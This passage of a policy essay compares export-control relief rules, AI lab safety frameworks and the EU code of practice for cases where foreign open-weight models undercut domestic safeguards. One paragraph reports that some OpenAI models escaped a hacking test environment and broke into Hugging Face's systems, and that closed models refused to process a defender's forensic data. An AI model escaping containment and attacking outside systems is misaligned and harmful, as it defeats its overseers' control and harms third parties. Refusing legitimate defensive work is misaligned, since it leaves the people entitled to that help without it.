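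The policy also has three commitments that depend on competitors, all of which would make Anthropic more cautious. Two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and clearly no competitor will soon match it, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
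- If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protection, and delay its own models if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The promise to match the other developers no longer applies if even one competitor with a highly capable model is careless. Anthropic also admits that it often won't know whether one of these situations has arisen.

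OpenAI starts with strict requirements and may relax them if a competitor is careless, while Anthropic starts with what it thinks it can do alone and does more if competitors are careful. In both cases, a careless competitor leads to weaker protection than there would otherwise be, but only OpenAI has promised to announce when this happens.

Companies can also rewrite a voluntary policy altogether, as Anthropic did in February. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy, and the company must publish and explain them. A company that can amend its own policy can adjust its commitments regardless of what others have released, even without an adjustment clause.

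### The EU's safe reference models

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI eases developers' duties for the opposite reason. A developer that signs the code may do less testing and reporting on a model that is no riskier than a reference model whose own risks are acceptable. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, so in practice it will often choose one of its own earlier models. A competitor's dangerous model cannot serve as the reference, even if many people have downloaded it.

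The code avoids a race to the bottom, but it gives no relief to a developer whose safeguard foreign supply has made useless. The EU can partly avoid that problem by applying its rules to foreign developers too. The AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules for these models since 2 August 2026. But people outside the EU can use a model that its developer never offers in the EU, and people inside the EU can download a copy that someone else has posted.

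The table compares these arrangements with Part 768.

| Rule | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | Publicity | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 768 | A comparable foreign item defeats the control | Four criteria, usually with several types of evidence | Secretary of Commerce, unless the President overrides | Federal Register notice | BIS can recommend restoring the control if supply stops |
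| OpenAI | Another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation, and a judgement that overall risk will not meaningfully rise | Not named in the clause; usually OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI must acknowledge the change | None stated |
| Google DeepMind | Similar public models have few safeguards | One factor among several | Google DeepMind | No announcement required | None stated |
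| Anthropic (adds caution) | Anthropic has a clear lead, or competitors have strong safeguards | "Clear" or "strong" evidence | Anthropic | No announcement required | Delay for a lead ends when the lead does |
| EU code of practice | A reference model with acceptable risk is at least as risky | Detailed knowledge of both models | The developer, under the Commission's supervision | Reports go to the Commission | Ends if the reference model no longer qualifies |

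Only the US government has to gather evidence on other suppliers and publish its finding under fixed deadlines. The companies decide for themselves, and outsiders have no procedure for challenging their decisions. But the companies can act on their clauses much faster, which matters when open models are only months behind closed ones.

### Comparing a model with the past or the present

A developer can measure the danger its model adds against everything already available, but then each release by another developer makes its own model look safer. Meta took roughly this approach in its February 2025 framework, where the most serious level covered models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. An ability that attackers could already get elsewhere would presumably not count.

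Other frameworks compare models against a fixed baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the EU, compares the help a model gives novices in making known biological or chemical weapons with the help they could get from tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is set against a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. The release of a new foreign model therefore cannot make a dangerous model look harmless by either measure.

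Suppose tools from 2021 score 10 on a test of dangerous ability, and a developer must add safeguards to any model that scores at least 20 points above the baseline. Four developers release models without safeguards, one after another.

| Release | Score | Points above the previous release | Points above the 2021 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Second | 40 | 15 | 30 |
| Third | 55 | 15 | 45 |
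| Fourth | 70 | 15 | 60 |

If each developer compares its model with the latest release, no model ever needs safeguards, even though the last one is 60 points more dangerous than the tools of 2021. Every model after the first needs safeguards if developers compare with the 2021 tools instead.

The fixed comparison, however, does not account for what other developers have since released. Once anyone can download a model that scores 40, a safeguard on another model that scores 40 prevents much less harm than it would have in 2021. A regulator could use a fixed comparison to decide which models need safeguards and a current one to decide whether a particular developer deserves relief.

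### Exempting open-weight models

In 2026, the US government has considered three responses to foreign open-weight models: exempting American open models from the rules, restricting foreign models in the United States, and negotiating with the governments of the countries that produce them.

The US government has so far mostly exempted American open models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* describes. The order directs agencies to develop classified tests for identifying the most capable models, and lets developers voluntarily give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. It expressly does not authorise mandatory licences or approvals for developing or releasing models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic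 models, so the order did not rule out compulsion under other laws.

The voluntary testing framework that the White House issued in August excludes open-weight models. The exclusion spares open developers the burden of testing, but testing before release matters most for open models because their developers cannot later add a filter that applies to every user.

On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. OpenAI and Google signed soon afterwards, and within days the letter had 77 signatories. The signatories argued that open weights increase competition, keep customers from depending on one provider and give defenders the kinds of tools that attackers already have. They also wanted more computing power for startups and researchers, and narrow legal remedies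 for unlawful distillation instead of broad restrictions on the technique.

Many signatories had a commercial interest in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, and Meta publishes such models. But an incident from the same week supports their point about defenders. During a test of hacking ability, some of OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said it used an open Chinese model to help contain the attack because leading American closed models refused to process the forensic data. The closed models could not tell that the request came from a defender.

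The incident shows the drawbacks of a broad cyber safeguard, but it is weaker evidence that all safeguards on open models are unwise. Hugging Face would have lost nothing if the Chinese model had been unable to help with pathogens. A safeguard that withheld help with building exploits could still have interfered with Hugging Face's work, depending on how well the model could analyse an attack without that ability.

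Anthropic and Amazon were not among the 77. On 27 July Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He agreed that open weights give customers more choice and control, but did not accept that they reliably help defenders more than attackers. He proposed tighter controls on advanced chips, action against large-scale distillation, and safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models, so the first two proposals would also hold back its competitors.

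### Restricting foreign models at home

Calls to restrict Chinese models grew after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused the company of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable and using restricted Nvidia chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and "Entity List designations" were possible for Chinese firms whose distillation amounted to theft. Moonshot had already denied distilling American models and credited its own design. Several researchers told CNN there had been too little time for distillation on the alleged scale. Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two and a half weeks before Kimi K3 came out.

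The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send controlled items without a licence. Adding Moonshot to it would make it harder for the company to get American chips, but would not in itself stop Americans from downloading Kimi K3. Sanctions, by contrast, could restrict Americans' dealings with the company. Neither penalty would remove the weights from computers that already hold them.

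Nearly 200 startups, organised as the Little Tech Association, wrote to President Trump on the day of Bessent's warning, asking the government not to ban Chinese open models. They argued that a ban would raise small companies' costs and strengthen the few large American providers. By late July the government had only threatened such measures.

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open models, which the cybersecurity news outlet The Record covered in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They acknowledged that such models are cheap, easy to customise and good, but considered their growing use a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. They recommended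 barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and building up American open models.

A ban on federal contractors using Chinese models could protect the government if a model had hidden flaws or a developer stopped supporting it. It would do almost nothing about misuse, because criminals could still use the models without a federal contract. The proposal to build up American models could reduce misuse only if those models had durable safeguards and people preferred them to Chinese ones.

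Restrictions on Chinese models also have to define which models count as Chinese. Many developers build on models from abroad, and a version of Kimi K3 fine-tuned by a company in California is partly American. A rule covering all such derivatives would be difficult to enforce, but developers could easily evade a rule that covered only the original weights.

### Negotiating with China

The United States and China have held talks on AI safety since September 2026. Of the three approaches, only negotiation could reduce the danger of future foreign models without depending on American users to avoid them. The Chinese government has authority over the developers of most of the strongest open models, and it might want safeguards because hackers have used Chinese models against targets in China. Its October proposal for AI export controls also suggests that it is willing to control the export of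 some models.

Critics of this approach can point to the accusations against Moonshot as evidence that the two sides do not trust each other. China might ask for access to advanced chips in return, and supporters of chip controls would see that as a bad trade. The talks could also take a long time while developers keep publishing models.

An agreement on open models would be easier to verify than most arms agreements, because American testers could download the models and check for a promised safeguard. Closed models would be harder to check, because a developer could give testers a different version from the one it uses itself.

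The American exemption for open models weakens the US position in such talks, as lifting an export control early would. The United States could offer to impose the same safeguard on its own developers, but it would then need a rule for the period before China complied.

### A safeguard rule that borrows from export law

Suppose Congress required developers of open-weight models to keep their models from helping users build software exploits. An independent laboratory would try to restore that ability in each model with a fixed amount of fine-tuning, then test the result. The law would allow relief when a foreign developer published a comparable model without the safeguard. Part 768 has most of the elements of this relief provision, but each would need changes.

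The government would first have to publish a finding. A developer, C, would file a claim naming the foreign model and the safeguard it wanted relief from. The responsible agency would have 60 days after receiving the claim to publish its finding, with the date of the foreign release, the test results, the number of attempts and its reasons. Part 768 allows four months after BIS accepts the evidence, about as long as GLM-5.2's estimated lag behind the best closed models on cyber tasks.

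A published finding would also tell criminals which free model was best for their purpose. The agency could reduce this problem by leaving out the most detailed results, but then outsiders could not check its work as thoroughly. It is also hard to decide what should happen when the agency misses a deadline. The 1979 Act eventually ended the licence requirement if the Secretary took too long, which put pressure on officials to act. For model weights, automatically lifting the requirement could permanently release something dangerous, while automatically refusing the claim would reward delay. As a compromise, a second accredited laboratory's results could decide the claim if the agency missed its deadline.

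The agency would need to test the dangerous capabilities of the foreign model against those of C's model without its safeguard. Testers would give both models the same tools, fine-tuning and number of attempts, but small samples could easily mislead them. If C's model succeeded in 30 of 50 attempts (60%) and the foreign model in 24 (48%), the foreign model could be anywhere from 7 percentage points better to 31 points worse. With 500 attempts each and the same success rates, it would probably be between 6 and 18 points worse.

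If the law counted models within 10 points as comparable, the burden of proof would decide this case even after 500 attempts, because neither C nor the agency could prove whether the gap was above or below 10 points. The claimant should bear the burden, because a wrong refusal loses a developer some months of sales, while a wrong approval cannot be reversed. In the 1980s, Congress did nearly the opposite for exporters by requiring officials to accept a supported claim unless they had reliable evidence against it.

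Cost should not prevent testing on this scale. At the prices the UK testers estimated for a long simulated attack, 500 attempts would cost about $23,000 on GLM-5.2 and $42,500 on a leading closed model. But a test measures only the abilities its designers thought of. For biology, the laboratory would also need uplift studies.

Relief would cover only what the foreign model matches. If the foreign model scored 35 on the test and C's scored 70 without its safeguard, C could publish a version that scored no more than 35 after hostile fine-tuning. Relief from the exploit safeguard would not affect a biological safeguard. C also could not use the relief for a model that ran on much cheaper hardware than the foreign one.

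This limit may be hard to meet because developers cannot set a model's hacking ability to an exact number, and filtering training data tends to remove whole subjects. Two models with the same score may also be good at different things. If the foreign model mostly breaks into web browsers and C's mostly attacks industrial equipment, an average score of 35 would hide a new danger. The agency could follow section 768.10 and require C's model to be no better on any important type of task, but then many reasonable claims would fail.

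The President could override a finding to support negotiations. Part 768 allows up to 18 months for this, during which several generations of open models might appear. A three-month limit, renewable once with a public report on the talks, would suit the technology better. The President would have to publish the reasons for the override and an estimate of its cost to American developers.

In export control, successful negotiations cut off the foreign supply, and the control stays. Negotiators cannot do that with published weights, because nobody can recall the copies. At best, they could get an agreement that future foreign models will have the safeguard. The old foreign model would still score 35, so C would still deserve relief up to that level once the override ended. The override would therefore only strengthen the United States' position in the talks. If the foreign government refused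 to negotiate seriously, American developers would have waited for nothing, and a President who disliked the finding might start talks just to postpone relief.

The agency would review its findings when conditions changed. Because foreign supply would not disappear, the likely reasons for a review would be a better foreign model, new evidence that the earlier test was wrong, or security patches that made the ability less dangerous. A better foreign model could widen the relief, and security patches could end the need for the safeguard.

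If a review found that the relief had been a mistake, the finding would affect only later releases, because C's model would already be on thousands of computers. To leave time for correction, the agency could require C to offer the model on its own servers for a month before publishing the weights, much as Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights. C could then cancel the release if serious misuse appeared. But attackers who planned to fine-tune the model would have good reason to wait until the weights were published.
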